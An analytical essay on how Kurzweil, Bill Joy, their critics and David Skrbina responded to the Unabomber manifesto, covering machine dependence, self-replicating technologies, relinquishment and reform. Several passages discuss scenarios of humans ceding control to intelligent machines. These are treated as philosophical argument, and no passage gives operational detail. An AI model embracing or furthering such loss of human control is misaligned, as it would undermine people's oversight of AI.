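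Kurzweil concedes more in the dialogue that closes the chapter, in which an imaginary reader, later named Molly, questions him. She asks whether people have already drifted into dependence on machines. He replies that they have, though machines are not yet intelligent enough for everything Kaczynski describes. He calls the manifesto as persuasive an account of the harms of technology as any other, and quotes James Q. Wilson's praise of its calm, careful prose. He omits Wilson's reservation that its reasoning holds only if one accepts the opening claim.

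Molly objects that he is discrediting the Luddites by making Kaczynski their spokesman. Kurzweil accepts the complaint as legitimate and says he could defend the quotation as an example of violent Ludditism. When she presses him, he admits he was surprised by how much of the manifesto he agreed with.

Kurzweil agreed that society cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad ones. He disagreed with Kaczynski about whether the bad outweighs the good. He did not think Kaczynski's judgement was crazy, but he believed the possible gains were worth the risk, and admitted that he could not easily show this. These gains included health and longer lives, but he cared most about expanding knowledge and the mind, which he called a spiritual quest. When Molly asks whether he would risk the survival of the human race for it, he answers, "Yeah, basically."

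This is unusually frank, and it puts Kurzweil in a position similar to Kaczynski's. Kaczynski would let people starve for a kind of freedom they may not value as highly as he does, while Kurzweil would expose them to a risk of extinction for a quest many of them have never joined. Kurzweil notes that material benefits are what attract society to technology, so he cannot claim that people have accepted the risk for his reasons.

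The two also argue about the bombings. Kurzweil says he is glad that Kaczynski is in prison, but thinks that terrorism is effective. Molly thinks it makes the terrorist's ideas look crazy. Kurzweil replies that people also reason that anyone who goes to such extremes must feel strongly and may have a point. It is believable that people react this way, but their reasoning is no better than dismissing the ideas because of the crimes, since strong feelings are not evidence that a theory is true.

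Near the end of the dialogue, Kurzweil tells Molly that people should not see technology as an impersonal, inexorable force. She reminds him that he has been calling its advance inexorable. He concedes that nobody is going to stop it, but insists that people can shape its direction, as he has tried to do in his own work. Kaczynski, by contrast, believed that people could stop technology but could not steer it.

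Kurzweil's reply does not refute the thesis of technological autonomy. His reading machines show that an inventor can put a particular technique to good use, which is consistent with the thesis, but not that anyone controls the overall course of technology. He had also just agreed that technology's good and bad parts are inseparable, and he did not explain how people could steer between them.

Kurzweil's own forecasts illustrate the drift toward dependence on machines fairly well. He predicted that in 2019 the law would still require a human to take responsibility for each decision, but people would make few decisions without significant help from machines. In his scenario for 2029, a character named Molly has a patent dispute before a machine magistrate. Such magistrates are officially the agents of a human judge, but they make most of the decisions. Molly says there is "really no choice"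 because the issues are too complicated, and she considers this a very good development. Kaczynski had also described people leaving decisions to machines because the issues were too complicated, but he thought it would be a catastrophe.

Kurzweil also imagined Kaczynski writing a second manifesto. In the scenario for 2029, a guard has smuggled it out of the prison in Florence, Colorado, and the more strident opponents of technology treat it as a kind of bible. The real Kaczynski kept writing too, and discussed Kurzweil in a 2016 book. In *The techies' wet-dreams*, Kaczynski (2016) placed him among the "techies" who treat speculative ideas about the future as near certainties, and called some of their fantasies "astonishingly grandiose".

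## Bill Joy's essay of 2000 and the replies to it

Joy copied Kurzweil's quotation into "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the cover story of Wired magazine's April 2000 issue. He was a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large American computer company. He had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped develop the programming language Java. In the essay, he proposed that scientists give up some of their research.

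Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he and Kurzweil both spoke at a technology conference. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle from their panel. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor and was taken aback to hear him describe them as a near-term possibility.

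Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy felt sure that it understated the dangers, and he was most troubled by a passage from Kaczynski on intelligent machines. Searle's objection that machines cannot be conscious does not answer Kaczynski's argument, which only requires machines to make better decisions than people do. They could do that without being conscious.

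Joy had his friends read the passage in Kurzweil's book, then watched them discover that Kaczynski had written it. This was a rough test of whether they would commit the genetic fallacy and judge the argument by its author, but Joy did not report how any of them reacted.

Joy then at first withheld the author's name from the readers of Wired in much the same way. He printed all three paragraphs under Kurzweil's heading, "The New Luddite Challenge", introduced them only as a troubling passage from Kurzweil's book, and named Kaczynski immediately afterwards.

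Joy also flew to Los Angeles to discuss his worries over dinner with Danny Hillis, who had cofounded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Hillis answered that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to it. Joy concluded that his friend was at peace with the risks. Kaczynski could have accepted Hillis's prediction. He too expected people to adjust to each small change, and he thought they would lose control because of it.

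### What Joy accepted from Kaczynski

Joy wrote that he was no apologist for Kaczynski. One of the bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, the Yale computer scientist, and Joy, like many of his colleagues, felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane". He also called him a Luddite, but added that saying so did not dismiss his argument. Though he found it difficult to acknowledge, he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

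Joy's concession is narrow. He discussed nothing else in the manifesto, and the concession does not commit him to its ideas about the power process, its attack on leftism or its call for revolution. He also offered no evidence for his view that Kaczynski was insane, but his argument did not need any, because he judged the reasoning separately.

Joy's account of what the passage got right is less careful. He read it as a description of unintended consequences, like the resistance that bacteria developed to overused antibiotics and mosquitoes developed to DDT. He attributed such consequences to complex systems, whose many interacting parts make the effects of a change hard to predict. But in Kaczynski's passage the machines can work exactly as their designers intended, and people become dependent on them because they work well. Joy came closer to this reasoning later in the essay, when he wrote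 that a series of "small, individually sensible advances" leads to great power and great danger.

Joy also found the roboticist Hans Moravec "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". Moravec compared robots to the North American mammals that reached South America and eliminated almost all its marsupials. In a completely free market, he thought, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. This forecast is as bleak as Kaczynski's, but Moravec's robots outbid people instead of making them dependent. Taxing the robots could keep people from being outbid, but the government could still come to depend on machines to run the tax system.

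Joy added in a footnote that the newspapers had published the manifesto "under duress", which Kurzweil had not mentioned. He agreed with Gelernter, who had called the decision a tough call. Publishing meant giving in to terrorism, and the bomber might have been lying about stopping. But publishing might also end the killing or lead a reader to recognise the author, as it did. Gelernter said he would have advised the papers not to publish and was glad, he guessed, that they had not asked him.

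Joy reprinted three paragraphs of the manifesto while agreeing with a man who would, with some hesitation, have kept it out of the newspapers. The two positions are compatible, because in 1995 the papers were meeting a killer's demand, whereas by 2000 Kaczynski was in prison and Joy was under no threat. But Joy did not make this defence. He said only that he felt compelled to confront the argument, and he did not consider whether reprinting it gave Kaczynski the readers he had killed people to get.

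### Self-replication and dangerous knowledge

Joy's main argument, which does not depend on the passage, concerns genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom or molecule by molecule) and robotics. He grouped them as "GNR" because he expected all three to produce things that could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a tiny robot could multiply and spread. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that replication could get out of control there. At worst it disabled a machine or a network, but he thought it might destroy much more in the physical world.

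Joy also thought these technologies would be easy to obtain. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had usually needed large-scale work. He expected the new technologies to require only knowledge. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and warned that it would give extreme individuals a power previously held only by states.

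Joy feared that genetic engineering could lead to a plague, released deliberately or by accident. He also feared that nanotechnology could produce "gray goo", artificial replicators that outcompete living things and destroy the biosphere. The engineer Eric Drexler had described this danger in the 1980s, but Joy had mostly stopped worrying about it until the summer of 1999, when a physicist told him that single-molecule electronics had become practical. He now expected that by 2030 manufacturers could build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he considered enough for Kurzweil's and Moravec's robots.

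The argument is strong if its premises are true. When millions of people can each start a catastrophe, one person can cause it on purpose or by mistake. But the premises were much better supported for biology than for robotics or nanotechnology, because germs already replicate and nobody had built a self-replicating robot or nanomachine. The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar objection in a letter that Wired printed that July in *Rants & Raves* (2000). He thought the real danger came from biotechnology, and that anyone who built a self-reproducing robot would use the more powerful designs that biologists were discovering.

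Kaczynski also appears in the essay as an example of the extreme individuals Joy feared. Joy recalled Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist releases a new disease to avenge the murder of his family, and remarked that "we're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist". Kaczynski's bombs could kill only the few people near them. But he had written that he would accept the many deaths a sudden collapse would bring, so it was reasonable to wonder what he might have done with a weapon that spread by itself.

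Joy used Kaczynski both as a source of argument and as an example of the person to fear, without discussing how the two fit together. Kaczynski's passage on intelligent machines describes a loss of control that could happen without anyone intending harm, while the fear of an engineered plague is largely a fear of people who do intend it, so a remedy for one may not address the other. Keeping dangerous knowledge away from individuals would not stop people from leaving their decisions to machines. It might even worsen the problem Kaczynski described, because governments and companies would need more power over individuals to do it.

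### Relinquishment compared with revolution

Joy considered two ways to avoid extinction and rejected both. Some people wanted to colonise space, but he asked who would take responsibility for those left behind, and thought the dangers might follow the colonists anyway. Drexler had suggested a nanotechnological shield that would protect the biosphere like an immune system, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. He concluded that the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of some knowledge.

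Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. As he described it, the United States realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that others could then copy them easily. It gave them up without waiting for anyone else, and international conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed.

Joy wanted to enforce relinquishment with a verification system like that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. Inspectors would have to check computer networks as well as laboratories, and companies would have to reveal more of their research in return for new protection of their intellectual property. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and would need the courage to report violations. Joy admitted that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy and freedom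 of action.

Joy wanted governments, companies and professions to restrain a small part of the industrial system. Kaczynski thought this kind of reform must fail, and wanted to destroy the whole system. Joy sometimes sounded as if he thought technology was autonomous. He wrote that progress can "take on a life of its own" and that the new century had "no plan, no control, no brakes". He also noted that work on the atomic bomb continued after Germany's defeat had removed its original purpose. But he thought people could still change course, even though they had so far failed to control technology.

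Kaczynski had argued that restrictions on a technique eventually lapse while the technique remains available, and Joy's example does not answer him very well. The Soviet Union signed the convention on biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to develop them, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention also had no inspection system that Joy could use as a model. Negotiators were still trying to add one in 2000, and the talks collapsed the next year. Joy conceded that the new technologies would be harder to control, because their commercial and military uses are not clearly separate. Still, a restriction can be worth having even if some people evade it or it eventually fails. Delaying an engineered plague by 30 years, for example, would give doctors more time to prepare.

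Near the end of the essay, Joy came close to Kaczynski's view on another subject without mentioning him. He wrote that growth had not made people completely happy and that they need "meaningful challenges and sufficient scope", which is fairly similar to Kaczynski's idea of the power process. But Joy hoped people would find other outlets for their creativity and learn altruism from writers such as the Dalai Lama. Kaczynski would probably have called many of those outlets surrogate activities.

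### How readers treated the quotation

In March 2000, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* reported that "sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals" had already pounced on Joy's quotation of Kaczynski, although Joy's thesis was about something else. The article named none of them, and the published replies contain few attacks of this kind.

Wired printed more than 80 responses in July, and only two named Kaczynski. Amy Larkin, an executive producer, quoted his sentence about whether people would be foolish enough to hand over all power to machines. She answered that people had already surrendered their air, land and water to the automobile. The car was also Kaczynski's main example, in a part of the manifesto that Joy had not quoted. George Dyson, a historian of technology, thought that much of what "the Kurzweils" hoped for would never happen and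 that much of what "the Kaczynskis" feared already had. He believed people were becoming parts of a machine too large for them to understand.

A third correspondent, the historian David Morton, objected that Joy quoted fearful remarks about what an elite might do to everyone else but seemed not to notice that he belonged to that elite himself. Morton did not say who had written the remarks.

None of the three held the quotation against Joy because of who had written it. The letters are limited evidence, because Wired chose which ones to print and had an interest in making the debate it had started look serious. But Douglas Dixon, who wrote about technology for general readers, also took the essay on its merits. *Our Technological Future* (Dixon, 2000) summarised Joy's case at length without mentioning Kaczynski, which was easy to do because the case rests on self-replication.

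Some readers confused Joy's views with Kaczynski's. Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, wrote that Joy described his own concerns as "New Luddite" thinking, and treated Kaczynski's premise that people would drift into dependence on machines as Joy's own. The "New Luddite" label came from Kurzweil's heading, and Joy had said plainly that he was not a Luddite. It was still fair to ask Joy to defend an argument in which he saw merit.

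In a later Wired interview, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), Joy stood by everything he had written but wished that people who read it on the web could more easily tell his words from the Unabomber's. He joked that he had been "hoist by my own device". He was partly responsible, since he had chosen to delay naming Kaczynski.

The clearest attempt to use the association against Joy came years later, when James Woudhuysen, a British writer on design and technology, republished one of his own articles from 2000. In a new introduction, prompted by a television drama about the Unabomber, he described Joy's essay as a doom-mongering attack "complete with a friendly reference to the Unabomber". This is unfair to Joy, who had called the bombings murderous and whose friend had barely survived one of them.

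The original article, Woudhuysen's *Tidings of Joy (NOT)* (2000), is fairer. Woudhuysen found it remarkable that Joy had opened with the quotation, but he acknowledged Joy's disgust at the murders and went on to argue with him. He was also one of the few critics who answered Kaczynski's passage directly, writing that people had depended more and more on machines since ancient times, "and a good thing too". That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks dependence is always bad. But people who relied on pumps and looms still decided what to do with them, and Kaczynski was worried about machines that would make the decisions.

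Woudhuysen's better argument was that Joy wrote as if anything possible would soon exist, and left out the labour and money needed to develop and produce it. The chip factories then under construction would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, even without molecular electronics. This is a good reason to doubt Joy's dates, though expensive technologies often become cheap later.

### Kurzweil's reply

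Kurzweil, who had published the passage before Joy did, quoted Kaczynski again in his October 2000 reply to Joy, *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil 2000). He shared Joy's concern about self-replication and said he had helped bring it to Joy's attention. He often defended Joy against people who thought self-replicating technologies impossible. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, for example, rejected relinquishment but also doubted that faster chips would become smarter, let alone replicate. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, called this scepticism shortsighted.

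Kurzweil disagreed with Joy about how much technology to give up. He wrote that Kaczynski wanted people to renounce all technology, and that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology, which he understood to be Joy's position, was only "slightly less sweeping". Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would rule out particular dangerous designs.

This puts Joy much too close to Kaczynski. A country without nanotechnology would still have hospitals, tractors and electricity. Joy may not have wanted to go that far, since he thought golden rice, a crop genetically engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But he never listed what he would prohibit, so his critics had to guess and tended to assume he meant nearly everything.

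Kurzweil also wrote that the senselessness of Kaczynski's tactics underscored the futility of renouncing technology. Kaczynski's murders are not evidence that renunciation is futile, though it may well be.

A few lines later, Kurzweil quoted a paragraph of the manifesto with approval, introducing it with the words "One observer wrote" and, as in his book, naming Kaczynski only afterwards. In that paragraph, Kaczynski uses the example of medicine to argue that people cannot keep the good parts of technology and get rid of the bad. Kurzweil granted that readers might reasonably resist treating Kaczynski as an authority, but thought he was right about this.

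Kurzweil had already conceded in his book that technology's benefits can't be separated from its dangers, but now he used this against Joy. If the same research leads to cancer treatments and to engineered plagues, a society that gives up the research also gives up the treatments. Kaczynski was willing to accept that loss, while Kurzweil wanted to keep the research and the treatments. Joy's proposal makes sense only if people can sometimes separate the benefits from the dangers.

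Kurzweil's own proposal also requires separating some of the bad parts of a technology from the good. He supported a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He also described Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a replicating machine has to get its instructions from a secure central server. If rules like these work, engineers can remove at least one bad part of nanotechnology and keep the rest, which Kaczynski said nobody could do. Kurzweil was probably right that the separation is easier for individual designs than for whole fields, but in that case he should not have endorsed Kaczynski's claim so broadly.

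Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses. People had feared that these would destroy the networks they infected, but defences had kept the damage to much less than a tenth of one per cent of the networks' benefit. He admitted that computer viruses do not usually kill anyone, and argued that people would respond far more intensely to something lethal. They probably would, but perhaps too late. The owner of an infected computer can restore the files and install better protection, but a new plague could kill millions before anyone had a vaccine.

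### Whether anyone could enforce relinquishment

Kurzweil also warned, as did many other critics, that a broad ban would drive research underground and leave the expertise to terrorists. Virginia Postrel's *Joy, to the World*, in *Reason*, mentioned in passing that Joy had "snagged" a scenario from the Unabomber manifesto. It summarised the scenario badly, as people becoming so dependent on robots that they bore themselves to death, and then argued against relinquishment on its merits.

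Postrel thought inspectors would have to watch every garage, basement and mountain hideaway on a planet of six billion people, when the authorities could not even find a suspected abortion clinic bomber hiding in the hills of North Carolina. She also challenged Joy's remark that people could decide what to relinquish if they agreed, as a species, on what they wanted. Since they do not agree, she preferred to develop as much knowledge as possible, so that society would have many ways to recover from a disaster. She noted that the United States had given up biological weapons but still inoculated its troops.

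Kaczynski would have been an even better example for Postrel. He made bombs in a cabin for years while the FBI looked for him, and it found him only because his family recognised his ideas. His case supports Joy's fear and Postrel's objection equally. If one man can hide for that long, it is very dangerous for individuals to be able to cause mass destruction, and very hard to stop them by inspection. Joy's proposal might still help, because a lone attacker would probably rely on discoveries made and published by professional scientists, who are much easier to regulate than someone in hiding.

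John Gilmore, a cofounder of the civil liberties group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to Wired that a worldwide police state to stop forbidden research would work about as well as the drug war. The novelist Vernor Vinge suspected that relinquishing a technology was a bad idea wherever the enforcers would need to keep it. That would leave a few people with a dangerous power, which is roughly what Kaczynski feared from an elite.

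The philosopher Max More thought relinquishment was wrong as well as unworkable. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he answered Joy without mentioning Kaczynski. More argued that partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people and leave dangerous technologies to the hateful and the power-hungry. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may save them from an infinite loss. More thought relinquishment would be a sensible bet if it required little sacrifice and were likely to prevent extinction, but that it had almost no chance of success and would deprive billions of people of cures for their diseases.

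Max More called ageing and death a "serial extinction" of humanity. The comparison makes the harm of delay vivid, but people who die of old age leave survivors who may eventually find a cure, and a real extinction would leave no one. He added that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because mere survival was not enough for him. Kurzweil had accepted much the same gamble in his dialogue with Molly.

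Freeman Dyson was more hopeful about restraint. He pointed out in Wired that biologists had imposed a moratorium on their own DNA research in 1975 and 1976. Larry Smarr, a computer scientist, wanted a conference like the one at Asilomar, California, where biologists had agreed on rules for containing their experiments. He thought their agreement had won public confidence and allowed the field to flourish. The moratorium and the Asilomar rules are better precedents for Joy than the ban on biological weapons, because the scientists gave up something they wanted to do. They also count against Kaczynski's belief that researchers will always press on, although the moratorium was short and nobody expected it to bind a lone attacker.

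Dyson nevertheless disliked the essay. He thought that regulation required trust between people with opposing views, and that Joy was more likely to create distrust. He did not say whether quoting the Unabomber was part of the reason.

### Brown and Duguid on society's brakes

John Seely Brown, who had directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid gave the fullest answer to Joy's claim that technology had no brakes. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they agreed that the dangers were worth discussing and that Joy was "clearly no Luddite". But they thought he had tunnel vision, following each technology into the future while overlooking the governments, courts, markets and protesters that would affect it.

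They gave several examples of such forecasts going wrong. In 1940 a physicist predicted that uranium would soon heat homes and power family rockets. In 1974 nuclear experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Genetically modified food seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers, regulators and campaigners turned against it. One company had earned less than $1 million from licensing an engineered corn called StarLink, but was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the contamination the corn caused.

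These cases are good evidence against the strong form of technological autonomy, because people changed the course of a major technology without a revolution. But the restraints worked on companies that sold their products openly and needed customers. They would be much less effective against someone who wanted to cause harm in secret.

Brown and Duguid also argued that replicators need a suitable environment, which people can change, as they do with sanitary codes and quarantine. An organism that kills its hosts too efficiently also destroys its own means of spreading. They noted that Thomas Malthus had expected the human population to grow 256-fold by 2000, when it actually grew about sixfold, and that his exaggerated fears had helped to justify cruel treatment of the poor. They warned that Joy's fears might likewise be used to make civil liberties look like a luxury. These limits on replication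 make total extinction less likely, but a plague that fell well short of extinction could still be the worst disaster in history.

They were least convincing about robots. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old, and cited a conference in 2000 where experts rated the chance that robots would displace people at zero out of five. Machines now converse fluently and write software, so this part of their reply is much less reassuring than it was in 2001.

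Brown and Duguid mention Kaczynski only in a note, as an example of how people who cut themselves off from social networks can become a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". That was true of a man with pipe bombs, but Joy argued that new technologies would enable such people to threaten society as a whole. Brown and Duguid are confident that scientists keep an eye on one another, but this offers little protection against someone who works alone, as Kaczynski did.

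By 2003 Joy had moved some way towards his critics. He told Reiss that few of their objections had been well considered, but that the most interesting ones concerned what needed to be done. He no longer looked to governments for enforcement. He said centralised strategies did not work and scientists should police themselves, though he expected them to accept limits only after a catastrophe. He had written two book manuscripts since the essay, and was holding back the second because he was not satisfied with its proposed remedies.

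## David Skrbina's correspondence with Kaczynski

Kurzweil and Joy each worked from a few paragraphs of the manifesto. David Skrbina, who taught philosophy at the University of Michigan's Dearborn campus, questioned Kaczynski directly. In November 2003 he sent a letter to Kaczynski's prison in Colorado, hoping "to challenge him on his views, to press him". The two men went on to exchange more than 150 letters, according to *The Unabomber's Pen Pal* (Young, 2012), a Chronicle of Higher Education article about Skrbina's teaching of Kaczynski's ideas. Young saw Skrbina as a sparring partner who also distributed Kaczynski's writings and sometimes advocated for them. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen later described Skrbina as "very sympathetic" to Kaczynski and as the only academic philosopher to have discussed his ideas in any detail.

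By 2005 Skrbina thought the letters and Kaczynski's prison essays would make a book. In NBC News' *Tech vs. society*, he said that American publishers kept showing interest, then telling him a few weeks later that their management had decided against it. A small Swiss firm, Xenia, published 400 copies in English in 2008. Two years later Feral House, an independent American publisher, issued a revised edition as *Technological Slavery*, with a corrected text of the manifesto and an introduction by Skrbina. Kaczynski disliked the title and was "deeply dissatisfied" with the book, which he thought disorganised. But he thanked Skrbina for questions that had pushed him to write down ideas he had been "incubating for years". In *On the Question of Technological Slavery* (2015), Skrbina wrote that neither of them made any money from the book.

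The book contains about 100 pages of Kaczynski's letters to Skrbina, dated from January 2004 to July 2005. It leaves out Skrbina's letters, so readers know his objections, and those of an unnamed colleague, only from the sentences Kaczynski chose to quote.

### Whether reform could work

The longest exchange was about reform. Skrbina and his colleague thought that societies usually cope with technology. A technical problem arises, people act once it begins to hurt them, and a compromise eventually reduces the harm to "a generally acceptable level". Their examples were slavery, political oppression, sanitation, and air and water pollution.

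Kaczynski answered the examples in a letter of 23 November 2004. He argued that democracy had spread because industrial democracies grew rich and won wars, and that it had often begun with an insurrection. Slavery had declined because industrial economies had more efficient ways of getting people to work, and even then it took a revolution to end it in Haiti and a civil war to end it in the United States. Slavery and undemocratic government had lasted for thousands of years, and he thought people could not wait that long for a solution to the problems of technology. Sanitation had improved, he wrote, because epidemics harmed the system as well as people. Governments had dealt with the pollution that everyone noticed, such as smog and stinking rivers, while industrial chemicals kept accumulating in the bodies of people in the Arctic.

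These replies partly succeed. Slavery in the American South did not end in a compromise, so it was an odd example for defenders of peaceful reform to choose. But Kaczynski measures the delay from the beginning of slavery, when he should measure it from the first serious efforts to end it. Campaigners in Britain organised against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire 46 years later, in 1833. That was far too long for enslaved people, but it is within the 40 to 100 years in which Kaczynski expected the crisis of industrial society to play out.

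Kaczynski based his replies on a theory he had set out in October 2004 and called "natural selection". According to this theory, the social groups that survive and spread are those with the traits that best suit them to do so, which he admitted is a tautology. He used it to argue that a society that gives up power or efficiency for human values will lose ground to societies that don't, so reform succeeds only where the system's interests coincide with those of human beings.

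This argument, the best in the letters, explains why a government that fears a weapon may build it anyway if it expects its rivals to do so. But Kaczynski also gives an example of people escaping this kind of competition. Readiness for war had long helped European states to expand. By 2004, he wrote, Western Europeans agreed so strongly that war among themselves was unacceptable that any country starting one would have had to fight all the others. Readiness for war had become a handicap. Kaczynski accepted that human will had brought about this change, and that a similar worldwide agreement was conceivable, though very hard to reach. Governments could in principle penalise the development of a dangerous technology in the same way. Kaczynski's argument requires this to be impossible, but his theory only gives good reason to think it would be difficult.

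He also has no independent way to identify the system's interests. When a reform succeeds, he concludes that it suited the system, and when one fails, he counts the failure as evidence for his theory, so it is hard to see what reform could count against it.

Kaczynski returned to the subject on 17 March 2005, giving 17 reasons why reform would fail. Several describe real obstacles. People often act too late. Kaczynski recalled that the chemist Svante Arrhenius had predicted global warming in the nineteenth century, yet nobody tried to do anything about it until recently. The benefits of a technology tend to be obvious and immediate, while the harm may be indirect and hard to trace. And someone who thinks everybody would be better off without cars still has good reason to drive one, because giving it up would be inconvenient and change nothing. Kaczynski compares this last problem to taxation,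 where each person would gain by keeping his own money, but he himself points out that governments solve that problem by making taxes compulsory.

He then listed 18 problems, including nuclear waste, surveillance, the extinction of species and the possible replacement of people by intelligent machines, and argued that nobody could solve them all separately and in time. Piecemeal reform was already working on one of the 18, the depletion of the ozone layer, even though it was a global problem. Governments had agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, and by the time he wrote, rich countries had stopped making most of them.

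Kaczynski's "star exhibit" was nuclear weapons. Almost every thinking person would be glad to be rid of them, he wrote, but after 60 years they were still spreading. He asked how reform could solve subtler problems if it could not solve such a simple one. The failure is serious, even though the United States and Russia had cut their combined stockpiles by more than half since the 1980s. But on his own theory this should be one of the hardest cases, because if competition rewards power, states will hold on to their most powerful weapons more tightly than to almost anything else.

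Kaczynski challenged Skrbina and his colleague to name one society that had solved so many serious problems by piecemeal reform. They could have asked him in return to name a revolution that had done so. The closest precedent he offered was the Russian Revolution, which destroyed the existing order. But the Communists then industrialised the country rapidly, as he had acknowledged in an earlier letter, and so expanded what he wanted to abolish. He also conceded that American reforms in the early twentieth century had dealt adequately with the grievances of the working class, though he thought it had taken labour violence to get the government's attention.

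Skrbina and his colleague expected people to act when they became uncomfortable enough, but Kaczynski answered that comfort is the wrong test. He feared that drugs, propaganda and entertainment would make people comfortable in conditions that ought to horrify them, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, and that each generation would accept what an earlier one had found degrading. He gave the example of revenge, saying that people once thought it shameful to submit to an injury but now leave retaliation to the courts because modern society needs order. Many readers will think this a change for the better. If their satisfaction with it does not count, then the disagreement is about what human dignity requires, and no record of successful reforms could settle it.

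The colleague had also insisted that anyone proposing something as extreme as revolution should prove the need for it "virtually beyond doubt". Kaczynski replied that continued progress might lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of freedom, so he did not have to be even 90 per cent certain. He added that the Western democracies could not have met this standard before fighting the Second World War. He was right that the standard is too high when revolution and continued progress are both dangerous. But he also had to consider how likely a revolution was to succeed, because an attempt could do enormous harm without bringing down the system. Skrbina himself wrote in 2015 that the odds of success were "slim".

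### The best level of technology, and the loss of art

In January 2005 Kaczynski replied to Skrbina's suggestion that people should seek "optimum levels of technology and social order". He compared the choice to a light switch, arguing that either the industrial system would continue and technology would take over everything, or the system would collapse and technology would settle at its own level. He saw no point in working out the best level because nobody would be able to bring it about.

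This follows only if reform is impossible, so it gives Skrbina no new reason to believe that reform is impossible. It also fits badly with a letter of August 2004, in which Kaczynski had drawn finer distinctions between technologies. He wrote that nobody could stop people from working steel or building a water wheel, whereas a car is useless if the refineries stop producing petrol. When Skrbina asked about primitive steam engines, Kaczynski guessed that they did not count as small-scale technology, because an isolated community would find an engine very hard to build and would have little use for it. These are judgements of degree, and a society could presumably stop somewhere on that scale. Skrbina doesn't seem to have given up his view, since he wrote in his introduction that "the whole question" was what level of technology to use.

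Skrbina also complained that Kaczynski undervalued art, music and literature and "virtually" advocated throwing them away. Kaczynski answered in April 2005 that getting rid of art was not one of his goals, though he expected the collapse to destroy much of it. He retold his father's story about how to catch a monkey. The hunter puts a peanut in a bottle with a narrow neck. The monkey reaches in and grabs the peanut but can't pull out its closed fist, and because it won't let go, the hunter picks it up. Kaczynski argued that people who cling to Western art will lose it anyway, along with everything else, since machines that replaced them would have no use for it. If the system collapsed in time, people would remain human and go on making art.

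Kaczynski admits the loss openly, and he makes a good point about participation. Among the Mbuti of central Africa, everyone joined in the singing and dancing, while most people in industrial countries only watch and listen. But the monkey in his story loses only a peanut when it lets go, while a sudden collapse would, by his own account, kill a great many people.

### Skrbina's five-step argument

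In his introduction to *Technological Slavery*, Skrbina reduced Kaczynski's case to five steps:

1. Human beings evolved under primitive, low-tech conditions, which are their natural state.
2. Technological society is radically different and puts unprecedented stress on people and on nature.
3. This stress will get much worse, until the system completely manipulates people and moulds them to its needs, which would be undignified, dehumanising and disastrous for nature.
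4. Nobody can reform the system so as to avoid this future.
5. Therefore, people must bring the system to an end.

Skrbina wrote that "the logic is sound," though he added that readers were free to challenge the premises. Philosophers usually call an argument valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Since Skrbina leaves the truth of the premises open, he presumably means that the argument is valid, but it isn't. If a doctor says that a patient's illness is painful, will get much worse and has no cure, it doesn't follow that somebody must end the patient's life.

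The argument needs at least two more premises to reach its conclusion: that people can bring the system down, and that the results would be better than the future described in the third step. Skrbina supplied a version of the second in 2015, when he wrote that the choice was between "big, but survivable, pain now" and "catastrophic pain later". Humanity might survive the first kind of pain, but many individuals would not. He didn't estimate how many, and without an estimate nobody can make the comparison the conclusion depends on.

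The first step is historically true, but the words "natural state" suggest more than the history shows. Students at the College of Charleston also studied the introduction, using a handout, *David Skrbina, Introduction to Kaczynski's Technological Slavery*, which objects that evolution may have fitted people to reproduce in primitive conditions, but that doesn't mean they were happy or fulfilled there.

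Skrbina argues for the second step early in his introduction. He compares the two million years of human existence to the life of a 50-year-old man. On that scale, people began to farm only three months ago, which represents 10,000 years. He imagines giving a 50-year-old hunter-gatherer a month on a farm, a month in a village and a month touring cities, and then handing him a suit and a house in the suburbs. But that man would struggle largely because he had spent 50 years learning to live differently, while people born in a city learn to live in one from infancy. Skrbina acknowledges this and replies that their bodies and minds are still "locked in the past", but that is the claim he has to prove.

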